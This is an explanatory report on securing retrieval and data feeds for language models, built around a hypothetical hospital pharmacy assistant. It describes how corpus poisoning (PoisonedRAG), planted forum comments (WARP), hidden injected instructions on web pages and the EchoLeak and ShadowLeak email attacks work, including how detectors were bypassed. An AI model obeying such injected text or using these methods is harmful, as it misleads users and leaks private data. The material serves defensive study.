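# Securing external data feeds for language models: source authentication, encryption and detection of tampering

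## What an external data feed is and how trust in it can fail

An external data feed is any source outside a language model whose content a program places in the model's prompt, the text the model answers from. Feeds include web pages, search results, document collections, mailboxes and APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data from one another. Developers use feeds because a model's training data ends at some date and doesn't include an organisation's own documents. The most common arrangement is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question.

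A feed also gives outsiders a way to attack a model. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker who can change what a model reads need not touch the model itself or anything the user typed. Much of the defence comes from ordinary computer security, which has good methods for showing who issued a text and whether anyone has altered it since. Securing feeds is difficult mostly because those methods do not show that the text is true or that a model can safely act on it.

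A hypothetical but ordinary software assistant in a hospital pharmacy answers pharmacists' questions about doses, interactions and recalls, and can draft stock orders and messages to wards. It reads data from a medicines regulator's API, a manufacturer's monthly pack of leaflets and prescribing documents, and whatever open web pages a search engine returns.

### From origin to prompt

For example, somebody at the manufacturer wrote the sentence in the pack that gives a drug's maximum daily dose (origin), and the company put the finished PDF on a download site (publication). The file then crosses several networks to reach the hospital (transmission), often through a delivery company that keeps copies close to readers to save time.

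Ingestion comes next, before anyone has asked a question. The hospital's software extracts the text from the PDF, cuts it into passages of perhaps a few paragraphs, and runs each one through an embedding model. The model turns each passage into an embedding vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages about similar things have vectors that lie close together. The software stores the vectors in a vector index, a database that can return the ones nearest to a question.

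When a pharmacist asks about the maximum dose, the same embedding model turns the question into a vector q, and the index compares q with the vector p of each passage. A common measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. In this example, the question is (0.8, 0.6), a passage on dosing is (0.6, 0.8) and a passage on storage temperature is (−0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so the similarity between the question and a passage is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, which is 0.96 for dosing and 0 for storage. The index returns the few best matches, a step called retrieval. The formula doesn't measure whether a passage is true. A passage that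 gives the dose wrong by a factor of ten uses almost the same words as the correct one, so it gets almost the same vector and scores about as well.

A program then builds the prompt from the developer's instructions, the retrieved passages and the question. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes a typical design in which the program joins the passages and treats them all alike. The model then writes an answer or, if the developer has given it tools, requests an action.

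The pharmacy's feeds travel this path at different speeds, and the speed determines what anyone has time to check. The monthly pack is a fixed collection that staff can compare with last month's. They can query an odd change and hold a file back, though the copy ages from the day it arrives. A page from live web search goes from a stranger's server to the prompt in seconds, and the hospital usually has no earlier version to compare it with. Some systems fall in between. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) models a store that takes in new passages continuously while users are asking questions. A poisoned passage is one that somebody has planted or altered so that the language model answers wrongly. In the paper's model, the attack succeeds if retrieval returns the poisoned passage before anyone contains it.

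The regulator's API reaches the assistant through a connector, software that gives a model access to an outside source. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented as an open standard to replace custom-built links for each source. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host is the application in front of the user. It creates a client for each source, and each client connects to exactly one server, which may run on the same machine or be reached over the internet. The host keeps the full conversation and sends each server only what it needs. This limits what a server can learn about the user but doesn't make its replies correct, and the host combines the replies from all the servers.

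The arrangement is now widespread. In July, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits. The protocol version released that month also lets a server specify how long a client may keep a reply before asking again. This caching reduces traffic, but it means that a model's answer may be based on a stored copy.

### Why a model may follow instructions it finds in data

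The old telephone network carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how engineers fixed this in the 1980s with a standard that sent control signals over a separate channel, so whistling no longer had any effect.

Language models have no separate channels for instructions and data. David C contrasts them with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL, and attackers long got their own commands run by typing them into web forms. Developers fixed this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database engine can never interpret the data as a command. A language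 model receives a single sequence of tokens (words and word fragments) and predicts the next token. If a developer uses a model to score CVs, the scoring instruction and the candidate's CV arrive in the same sequence. If the CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate, the model may respond as though the developer had written that too.

Text of this kind is called an injected instruction, and the attack is called indirect prompt injection. It is "indirect" because the attacker never types anything into the system. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that RAG makes the attack easier, since software inserts retrieved documents automatically and the model may treat them as trusted context. In the pharmacy example, a web page on kidney disease might contain an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for any assistant to say that a certain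 drug needs no dose reduction. Researchers have tested such attacks and measured how often they work.

Developers can label the data, train models to rank the developer's instructions above anything in a document, or scan for suspicious phrases. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one. He suspects that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection. This is an expert's judgement rather than a proof, but even if a complete fix is eventually found, designers should assume until then that some injected instructions will get through.

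Even a perfect barrier between instructions and data would not stop a poisoned passage that contains only false information. A leaflet with a false dose, for example, contains no instructions for the barrier to block. The model reads the leaflet, as the developer asked, and repeats the false dose.

### Authenticity, integrity, confidentiality and freshness

Security engineers check a piece of content in several separate ways. Medicines regulators regularly publish cases in which the content could have passed every one of these checks but was still wrong.

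Authenticity means that content comes from the party it claims to come from, which is nearly how the US standards body NIST defines it. The drug labels that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers through its API are authentic in that the companies submitted them and the FDA serves them. But openFDA's *Drug Labeling Overview* warns that the agency has neither altered nor verified the text, which may not match the labelling it approved.

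Integrity means that the content has not changed since that party issued it. In June 2026, the British medicines regulator reported that some packs of the antibiotic flucloxacillin contained the leaflet for amoxicillin, a different antibiotic, though nobody had tampered with them (MHRA, 2026). An integrity check would not catch the same mix-up in an electronic pack, because the file would match the manufacturer's original exactly.

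Confidentiality means that only those entitled to read something can read it. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has an API for its product records which, according to EMA's *Product Management Service (PMS) Public API* (2026), accepts only encrypted connections from registered users. An eavesdropper learns very little from such a connection, but a pharmacist using the API may still receive incorrect data, because EMA (2026) released it as a beta version in June and planned to keep correcting the data through the second half of the year.

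Freshness means that the content is the current version rather than an old one sent again. On 30 June 2026 a defect notice went out for a gabapentin oral solution. The version that the Business Services Organisation in Northern Ireland now lists corrects the expiry date of one batch, which the company had supplied incorrectly. A pharmacist who read the notice on the first day had the newest version, but it contained the wrong date.

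Genuine documents can also do harm when they are out of date. MHRA (2026) reported in March that the genuine leaflet in some batches of Onkotrone, an injection, lacked up-to-date information on how long women need contraception after stopping the drug. MHRA's *Class 4 Medicines Defect Notification* for a benzylpenicillin injection records that the cartons went out with a genuine but outdated leaflet.

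These were honest mistakes, but an attacker who takes over a trusted source gets the same result deliberately. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* therefore allows for malicious items with valid provenance, the record of where content came from and what was done to it on the way. Accurate content can also be harmful. A forum page on drug interactions can be accurate throughout and reach the hospital unaltered over an encrypted connection, yet include a comment with an injected instruction.

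### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, and changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" in a long document produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second document with the same hash. A hospital that holds the correct hash can therefore detect any change to a file, but it has to get that hash from somewhere the attacker cannot alter. Anyone can compute a hash, as the engineers' association IEEE points out, so whoever replaces a leaflet on a website can also replace the hash printed beside it.

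A message authentication code (MAC) deals with this by using a secret key k that the sender and receiver share. The sender computes a tag t = MAC(k, m) for the message m, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the tags match, somebody who holds k produced the message and nobody without k has changed it. IEEE's *Message authentication* distinguishes two goals, an unchanged message and a genuine sender, and a MAC meets both. But because the receiver also holds k and could have made the tag, a MAC can't prove to a third party who produced the message. A manufacturer would also need a different key for every hospital it supplies, since hospitals that shared a key could forge messages to each other.

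Public-key cryptography replaces the shared secret with a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key and gives the public key to everyone. In the example LinuxSecurity's *Security Dictionary* gives for secrecy, Alice encrypts a message with Bob's public key, and only Bob's matching private key can decrypt it. A digital signature uses the sender's key pair instead. The manufacturer computes a hash h of its document pack and then a signature s = Sign(private key, h). Any hospital can run Verify(public key, pack, s), which returns yes or no. According to the definitions NIST collects under *digital signature*, a signature provides authenticity, integrity and non-repudiation, meaning that the signer cannot credibly deny having signed, but not confidentiality. Anyone who obtains the signed pack can read it.

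A public key is useful only to someone who knows whose it is. A certificate states that a public key belongs to a particular name, such as a company or a web domain. It is signed by a certificate authority, an organisation whose own public key the hospital's software already trusts. The certificate confirms only the link between the key and the name, so a fraudster who registers a plausible-looking domain can obtain a valid certificate for it.

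A signature alone does not show that data is current. A manufacturer's leaflet from last year still verifies against the manufacturer's key. Issuers address this by including a date or version number in the signed data, where any alteration would invalidate the signature. Receivers then have to check that date or version number.

### Attackers, by what they can read and write

| Attacker | Can read | Can write | Opening in the pharmacy example |
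|---|---|---|---|
| Network eavesdropper | Unencrypted traffic on its network | Nothing, unless it also controls the connection | Questions sent to a search engine, perhaps with patient details |
| Public contributor | What any visitor sees | Comments, wiki edits, forum posts, pages of its own | Open web pages |
| Site's operator, or whoever has taken over the site | Every request to the site | Every page, with a different version for each visitor if it likes | Web pages; the manufacturer's download site |
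| Intermediary, such as a search engine, delivery network or connector server | Whatever passes through it in readable form | The same | All three feeds |
| Insider with access to the store | Stored passages and vectors | New, altered or deleted passages | The manufacturer's pack after ingestion |

Much of the research concerns attackers who can do little more than add text. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, treats as realistic an attacker who can insert documents into a collection but cannot read or delete existing ones. The attacker in *TriShieldRAG* (2026) can write to the collection and knows one question that a user will ask, but knows nothing about the embedding model or the language model. A "white-box" attacker, who does know the embedding model, can use it to calculate wording that makes a passage rank first, so results against the weaker attacker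 are little evidence of how well a defence would work against this one.

Write access is often easy to get, because forums, wikis and shared workspaces are designed to grant it. ASD's ACSC (2025), the Australian government's cyber security centre, issued joint guidance with American, British and New Zealand agencies that describes two inexpensive ways to tamper with large web datasets. One is to edit Wikipedia shortly before it takes one of its twice-monthly snapshots, so that the false text enters the published copy before volunteers remove it. According to one analysis, an attacker could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The other is to buy expired domains that a dataset still points to, which could cost as little as $60 for one image collection. The agencies were writing mainly about training data, but a retrieval system that loads a Wikipedia snapshot or follows an old link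 is exposed to the same attacks.

The insider's position depends on software that people seldom think of as a security boundary. A search library such as FAISS finds the nearest vectors but, as *TriShieldRAG* observes, does not track who owns a document or who may write one. The surrounding system has to enforce ownership and write permissions, and an attacker with legitimate write access is already inside that system.

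Defenders have given the stage before retrieval less attention than attackers have. Xu and colleagues classified 64 papers that mainly present attacks and 56 that mainly present defences. Of the attack papers, 42 describe planting content before retrieval, while 4 of the defence papers describe intervening at that stage. These counts do not measure danger, but most of the published defences evidently act after the bad passage is in the store.

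### What the pharmacy can know about each feed

EMA's API shows that a hospital still has to verify the server's identity and consider how current the data is, even though the regulator's API looks like the safest of the three. A registered user exchanges a secret for an access token that lasts one hour. The agency uses the token to identify the user, while the hospital relies on the server's certificate to confirm that the reply comes from the agency. How current the data is depends on how the assistant requests it. EMA states that an update appears at once when a user retrieves a product directly and no cached copy exists, that a search may lag by up to an hour, and that cached replies may stay unchanged for 24 hours.

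The agency is also partly an intermediary. According to the terms in EMA's *PMS Public API* (2026), it compiles the records from several databases and company submissions, and converts some of the data. National authorities have not formally validated the compiled records, and their own records prevail where there are differences. The terms also rule out business use during the beta, so a hospital could test an assistant on this feed but could not yet use it to run a pharmacy.

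The manufacturer knows the product best, but it issues its pack only once a month, so the newest page is about a month old just before the next issue. The company could sign the pack and the hospital could keep the signed original, but a signature on the PDF does not cover the passages and vectors that the assistant reads from the hospital's own store after ingestion. For some products, the hospital could compare the leaflet with a second copy. EMA's *Electronic product information (ePI)* describes a pilot that ended in August 2024 and made electronic product information available through a portal and an API.

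The hospital has no agreement with publishers on the open web and no key to check their data against. A certificate shows that a page came from the domain in its address, but not who wrote the comments on it, which the model reads along with the rest of the page.

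## Attacks on the content that models read

Researchers have studied attacks by people who can add documents to a collection, comment on a public page, run a website or send an email. Most results come from experiments, which show that an attack is feasible. A few come from observing what people have put on the live web, and these are a better guide to how much harm to expect.

### Adding passages to a collection

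In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) presented what they describe as the first attack that plants false knowledge in a RAG system. Their attacker can add a few texts to the collection but cannot read the rest of it or query the language model. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, and succeeds if the system gives that answer when a user asks the question.

A planted text P has to meet two conditions for this to happen. For a question Q and a false answer R, they are:

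- Retrieval: P is among the k passages whose vectors are most similar to the vector of Q.
- Generation: the model answers R when it reads P as the context for Q.

Malicious texts rarely worked unless they were designed both to be retrieved and to make the model give the false answer. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with a collection drawn from Wikipedia, the index always returned texts built only for retrieval, but the model gave the false answer to only 3% of the questions. Texts optimised only to force the false answer never reached the model, and their success rate was 2%.

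When the texts met both conditions, the attack nearly always worked. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question in collections of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts. Without knowledge of the embedding model, they achieved success rates of 97%, 99% and 91% against Google's PaLM 2. They counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared in the output. When they checked the Natural Questions outputs by reading them, the success rate was 98% for PaLM 2, but for GPT-4 it fell from 97% to 92%.

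The size of the collection gave almost no protection against five malicious texts among millions. The system put only five passages in the prompt, and on Natural Questions about 96% of those passages were the attacker's, so the model usually had no true passages to compare with the false ones. *PoisonedRAG* tested older models, such as PaLM 2, GPT-4 and Llama 2, on 100 questions per collection, all with short factual answers. Its percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often current models would give the attacker's answer.

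*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one planted text per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks. A single false passage can therefore change a system's answer even when the system also retrieves several genuine ones.

One of the comparison attacks in *PoisonedRAG* matters more to the pharmacy than the main result. Zou and colleagues planted false passages without the part meant to get them retrieved. These still produced the false answer for 69% of the target questions on Natural Questions, 57% on the web collection and all of them on the third. An ordinary leaflet with a wrong dose is a passage of this kind and can meet both conditions even if nobody designed it to.

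All of these experiments assume that the attacker can write to the collection. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) point out in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that this is often unrealistic for a private or curated store. They studied an attacker with no more access than any member of the public.

### Commenting on pages that agents keep retrieving

A deep-research agent is a program that splits a user's question into many web searches, reads the results and writes a report with citations. Zhang and colleagues found that, for many topics, these searches keep returning the same few pages, and that anyone can write on some of them. An outsider may therefore be able to poison the agent without predicting which searches it will run.

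They ran 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software, cryptocurrencies and food supplements, through three open-source agents called STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Pages from eight sites where users write the content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, made up 17–23% of everything the agents retrieved. To find the pages worth attacking, the researchers calculated a recurrence score for each page u:

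ρ(u) = (questions on the topic for which the agent retrieved u) / (all questions on the topic)

A page counted as recurring if an agent retrieved it for at least two questions on the same topic. OmniThink retrieved 40 recurring editable pages, Co-STORM 54 and STORM 163, and each agent retrieved at least one on at least 10 of the 11 topics. OmniThink retrieved the same product-comparison video for all 11 questions on one topic. The researchers chose topics on which people exchange advice and manipulation could be profitable, so retrieval across the web as a whole is probably less concentrated on the same pages.

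In Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP), an attacker finds a page that recurs in search results and adds a short recommendation to it. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with software placed between the agent and the search engine, so they posted nothing on the live web. The software added their text only when the search had already returned the chosen page. The text promoted an invented restaurant, app or service. In most experiments, the agents read only the snippet of about 25 words that accompanies a search result, and the researchers added about 13 words to it.

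| One altered page per topic | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the search returned the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Reports that named the invented product, out of all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Reports that named it, out of runs in which the search returned the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The figure in the middle row is the product of the other two. For Co-STORM, 0.606 × 0.506 gives 0.307. The paper's abstract describes the range of 38–51% as the share of reports that cite the planted text, but in the results it is the share that name the product once the search has returned the page. The chance that a user who asks one of these questions gets a report naming the product is lower, at 22–37%, because the search does not always return the page.

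Reports named an invented product only when the search had returned an altered page, so an attacker can gain by altering more pages. Altering three pages per topic raised the share of all reports that named one to 33–46%. Longer pages diluted the attack but did not stop it. When the agents read whole Reddit threads, the planted text of about 130 words made up 0.5–3.9% of what they retrieved, but 18–31% of all reports still named the product.

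The results varied widely by topic. When the search returned the page, Co-STORM named an invented roadside-assistance company in two thirds of its reports, and STORM did so in all of its reports. The three agents named an invented cryptocurrency in only 0–30% of theirs. The researchers guess that models are more cautious about unknown currencies than about unknown towing firms, but they did not test this.

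The two supplement topics, building muscle and losing weight, seemed safer because few editable pages recurred across the questions. The researchers suggest that health authorities and similar sites dominated the results on weight loss. They then tried 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts about supplements and other substances for which there is little or no authoritative evidence. Co-STORM encountered the altered content in 99 runs and named a non-existent compound in 46 reports, or 10% of all the questions and 46.5% of those 99 runs. The contrast suggests that health questions are most exposed when reliable sources contain little information about them.

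Zhang and colleagues ran this second test because of what happened after a draft of their paper became public. Moderators of supplement forums on Reddit reported that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers this way, and changed how they moderate. These reports are evidence of attempts, but nobody has counted how many users received a manipulated answer, or how many bought or took something because of one.

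The researchers made the attack easier by choosing target pages from the agents' own search records and by drafting each planted text with access to 80% of the topic's questions. They made it harder by putting the text at the end of the snippet or thread, where an agent is least likely to use it. All three agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger model might be harder or easier to mislead.

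The researchers could not run the attack on commercial agents without polluting the real web, so they examined only the agents' citations. Editable pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 3 of 748 (0.4%) from OpenAI's. A low share suggests less exposure to the attack but does not prove it, because an agent can use a page without citing it.

Moderators might also delete a planted comment before any search engine indexes it, and the study did not measure how long such comments survive. But Zhang and colleagues cite one case in which a single editor wrote hundreds of fake articles on Russian history for the Chinese Wikipedia, and other editors took more than a decade to discover them.

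### Three defences against planted comments

Zhang and colleagues tested three defences, one at each stage of an agent's work, from choosing sources to checking the finished report. They concluded that none stopped the attack without making the reports worse, but the evidence for this is stronger for some defences than for others.

Blocking sources is the simplest defense. The researchers stopped Co-STORM from using the eight editable sites, which removes any comment planted there. The average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and the agent did not search again to replace the missing ones. A grading model scored the reports at 4.26 out of 5 instead of 4.30. Zhang and colleagues think the true loss is larger, because the score mostly reflects writing quality and may not capture the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible for restaurant tips, but a hospital pharmacy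 that doesn't want forum advice on doses could accept the loss. The more serious weakness is that a fixed list misses other sites where the public can post, as well as reputable sites that an attacker has taken over.

Input filtering screens each retrieved text before the model reads it. The researchers tried a standard filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Such a filter can catch passages that attackers have optimised by computer, because these often read as gibberish. The planted recommendations, however, were fluent advertising copy and had lower perplexity on average than genuine forum posts. A filter that discards improbable text would therefore remove real users' comments and keep the planted ones. Even when the researchers reversed the test to flag probable text, three versions of it separated 300 poisoned snippets from 300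 clean ones only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.62–0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

These results don't rule out better input filters. Zhang and colleagues also considered asking a language model to judge every snippet. They calculated that this would add 7–11% to the number of model calls if the agent screened only editable pages, and 33–61% if it screened everything, but they did not measure how many planted comments such a judge would catch.

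Filtering the output means looking for signs of manipulation in the finished report. For each successful attack, the researchers compared the poisoned report with a clean report on the same question, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The average for Co-STORM was 0.857, while clean reports on different questions within a topic averaged 0.723. The poisoned report doesn't stand out because the planted text changes a sentence or two and leaves the rest unchanged. The baseline is somewhat lenient, since answers to different questions naturally differ more, and comparing two clean answers to the same question would have been stricter. In practice, though, a defender seldom has even one report known to be clean.

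### Instructions that site operators put in their own pages

A site's operator can put text in parts of a page that visitors don't see. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino (2026) looked for injected instructions that had already been published. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of such instructions. They added results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers.

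The search produced 31,206 candidates. Many were harmless, such as tutorials about the attack, so the researchers used rules and manual review to confirm the real ones. This left 15,387 injected instructions, of which 12,075 came from Common Crawl. Only the Common Crawl figure can fairly be used to estimate how common these instructions are, because the researchers had searched the other two services specifically for matching pages. The 12,075 instructions were on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in every million.

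That is a minimum, because a phrase search misses unusual wording, most other languages and text inside images. It also misses sites that show the instruction only to AI agents and serve a harmless page to all other visitors, including the archive.

Site operators wrote about 81% of the Common Crawl cases. Third parties contributed another 18% through material such as job advertisements, and fewer than 2% were in comments or other user posts. These figures are consistent with the Cornell Tech results, because Khodayari and colleagues would not have found a planted restaurant recommendation, which contains no suspicious phrase.

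About 87% of the full set of instructions were invisible to a reader, so a pharmacist who opened the page to check it would usually see nothing wrong. About 70% were in places that a browser never displays, such as comments in the page's source code and HTTP headers, the technical fields that a server sends ahead of the page. Headers alone held 7,887 instructions, just over half. Many others were in the visible part of the page but in tiny type or in a colour that matched the background.

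The instructions had several purposes, some of them defensive, and one instruction could fall into more than one category. The largest category, with 8,894 cases, was meant to disrupt an AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense. In 4,093 cases the purpose was to protect personal data or copyrighted text from automated reuse, and in 3,096 it was to expose visitors that were really bots. Many operators evidently wanted to keep AI systems away from their content. Only 1,521 instructions were meant to promote a product, a source or a person, and 13 were meant to extract secrets. The promotional instructions are a greater worry for the pharmacy than the disruptive ones, because a pharmacist would notice a page of random numbers but might believe a slanted summary.

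Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions work. They took 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, with each page in four formats. They read the answers from all 5,200 runs.

| What the model received | Followed the injected instruction | Failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the page's code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
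| HTML source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the page as a browser shows it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The models followed the instruction in 81 runs, or about 1.6%. Plain text was the riskiest format, particularly for small models, which complied in 8% of cases. According to the researchers, removing the code also removes the clues that a sentence was hidden, so an instruction in white letters looks like any other sentence. Many ingestion programs convert pages to plain text in this way because it is shorter and cheaper to process.

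The low figures for HTML and raw responses are less reassuring because many of those pages were too long for the model to process. The snapshot is better evidence that structure helps, since it had few failures and a compliance rate less than a third of that for plain text. Only the raw response, of the four formats, includes headers, so if software discards them, the model never sees about half of the instructions in the collection.

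In six runs, the model warned that the page contained an injected instruction and then followed it anyway. The commercial models gave warnings most often, in about a quarter of their runs, and followed the injected instruction in 0.6%. But summarising a page is an easy task to defend. The experiment didn't include agents that can send messages or spend money, or attackers who adjusted their wording to defeat a particular model.

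In April 2026, Google published a scan of its own, *AI threats in the wild*, based on several monthly editions of Common Crawl. The company searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether each one was out of place on its page, and had people review the results. It found pranks, attempts to win better treatment from AI search tools and attempts to drive agents away. A few pages tried to steal data or delete the reader's files. Most appeared to come from individuals experimenting, and Google saw little sign of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

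Google also found 32% more cases in its malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. The scan also didn't cover most social media, because the archive omits it.

The security company Forcepoint published its findings in the same week. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, these included pages that instructed AI agents to make a PayPal payment or send money through a donation link. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of their cases. Reuse alone doesn't prove coordination, because website owners often copy each other's code.

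These scans found injected instructions on the live web, some of them written to cause harm. They don't show that any agent made a payment or deleted a file. They also don't show that the problem is temporary, since about two thirds of the pages for which Khodayari and colleagues found a copy from a year earlier already contained an instruction then.

### Sending an email to a private feed

Anyone who knows a mailbox's address can write to it, even if few people can read it, so a language model that reads the mailbox can take in text from an attacker. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security demonstrated this risk with EchoLeak, a flaw they found and named in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers an employee's questions from the organisation's mail, documents and chats.

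*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Copilot that required only one email, written in ordinary business language and with no malicious attachment to alert a mail filter. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The instruction in it took effect later, when the employee asked Copilot a question and the software retrieved the email along with other material. Authenticating the sender and encrypting the connection would not have stopped the attack.

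Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the attack could extract any data in Copilot's context, which is whatever the assistant had gathered to answer the question. Fortune (2025) listed emails, spreadsheets and chats among the information at risk. The attacker needed no account at the organisation because Copilot used the employee's access. Microsoft had a detector for injected instructions and restrictions on outgoing links, but the researchers bypassed both.

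Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before either company announced it in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Both scores measure what an attacker could do, not the damage done.

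Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a deployed AI product. Researchers took the data to demonstrate the flaw. Microsoft told Fortune that the flaw had not affected customers, and no public evidence contradicts this. Outsiders can do little to check, because the service runs on Microsoft's servers and the attack was designed to go unnoticed by the employee.

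A similar flaw called ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research when a user had connected it to Gmail. Again, one email with hidden instructions could make it send private mail to an attacker. The data left from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so an employer monitoring its own network might have had no record of the theft. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that this case, too, is not evidence of actual victims.

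Willison (2025) had already seen variants of this pattern in a dozen products when he wrote *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. He argues that it appears wherever a system can access private data, is exposed to text from an attacker and can send data out. The pharmacy assistant already reads strangers' web pages and puts pharmacists' words into search queries that leave the hospital. If the hospital also connected it to patient records, it would meet all three conditions.

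## Authenticating the source and encrypting the connection

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind web addresses that begin with "https", protects against people on the network who read or change data in transit, and against servers that impersonate others. If the pharmacy can't rule out these attacks, it has no reason to believe that a dose came from the regulator. TLS doesn't stop a planted comment on a genuine page, which reaches the model just as easily over a secure connection as over an insecure one.

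### A connection to the regulator's API, step by step

The current version, TLS 1.3, dates from 2018. In July 2026, the IETF announced a revised text in *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*. Rescorla describes the revision as a minor update in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*. In the pharmacy example, the assistant's software is the client and the regulator's API is the server.

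The first step is key exchange. The client sends a message containing a random number, the ciphers it supports and a "key share", and the server replies with its own key share. In the classic method, Diffie–Hellman, both sides know a prime p and a base g. The client picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p, the remainder when g^a is divided by p. The server picks a secret number b and sends g^b mod p. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, modulo p, and both get g^(ab) mod p. With p = 23, g = 5, a = 6 and b = 15, the client sends 8, the server sends 19, and both calculate 2. An eavesdropper sees the 8 and the 19 but neither secret. With numbers this small, the eavesdropper could find the secrets by trial and error, but real ones are far too large for that.

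Both sides derive encryption keys from the shared result and encrypt everything that follows. Eavesdroppers can't read this traffic, but the client doesn't yet know whose server it has connected to.

The server next sends its certificate, usually with others that link it to a certificate authority the client already trusts. The client checks the signatures and validity dates in this chain, and whether the server's certificate covers the domain name the client meant to reach. These checks don't prove the server's identity, because certificates are public and an impostor could send a copy of the regulator's.

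The server proves that it holds the private key in a message called CertificateVerify. It uses the key to sign a hash of all the messages exchanged so far, and the client checks the signature with the public key in the certificate. Those messages include new random numbers and key shares, so an attacker can't reuse a signature from an earlier connection. An attacker also can't run one key exchange with the client and another with the regulator, then pass the regulator's signature along, because the two exchanges contain different key shares and the signature wouldn't match the messages the client saw.

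Each side then sends a Finished message, which contains a message authentication code over the whole handshake:

Finished = HMAC(finished key, hash of the handshake messages so far)

HMAC builds a message authentication code from a hash function. If somebody has altered an earlier handshake message, for instance by deleting the stronger ciphers from the client's list, the two sides calculate different codes and the connection fails.

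The regulator's data travels in records of up to 16,384 bytes. The sender protects each one with authenticated encryption, which hides the content and detects changes in one operation:

encrypted record = AEAD-Encrypt(key, nonce, header, content)

Both sides derive the nonce from the record's position in the sequence. If an attacker changes, repeats or moves a record, decryption fails and the receiver has to close the connection.

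The client has now verified that the server holds a private key certified for that domain name and that nobody changed the records in transit from the server. These checks don't show whether the data was correct when the server sent it. When the client reconnects, the two sides may reuse a key from the first connection and skip the certificate, in which case the proof of identity dates from that first connection.

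An attacker who can't alter a record can still cut the connection and leave the reply incomplete. TLS has a closing message for this reason, and Rescorla warns that without it the receiver can't verify that it has everything the server sent. A drug record in a structured format usually fails to load if the end is missing, but a web page may load normally without its last paragraph, which could be the one on contraindications.

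TLS protects data only in transit. Once the client has decrypted a reply, the hospital cannot prove to an auditor where the text came from, so some issuers also sign the content itself.

### Certificate checks, domains and wrongly issued certificates

Rescorla's standard leaves the details of checking certificates to the software that uses TLS, and many failures begin there. In Python's widely used requests library, programmers can switch the check off with one setting, verify=False, and a developer who meets a certificate error during testing may add it and forget to remove it. The handshake then succeeds with any certificate, including one an attacker has just made, so the data is still encrypted but may come from the attacker.

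Even a careful check confirms only a domain name. Staff type the regulator's address into the configuration once, so they would have to mistake a lookalike domain for the real one at that moment. Pages from live search are more exposed because the software follows whatever addresses the search returns, and no one checks the spelling.

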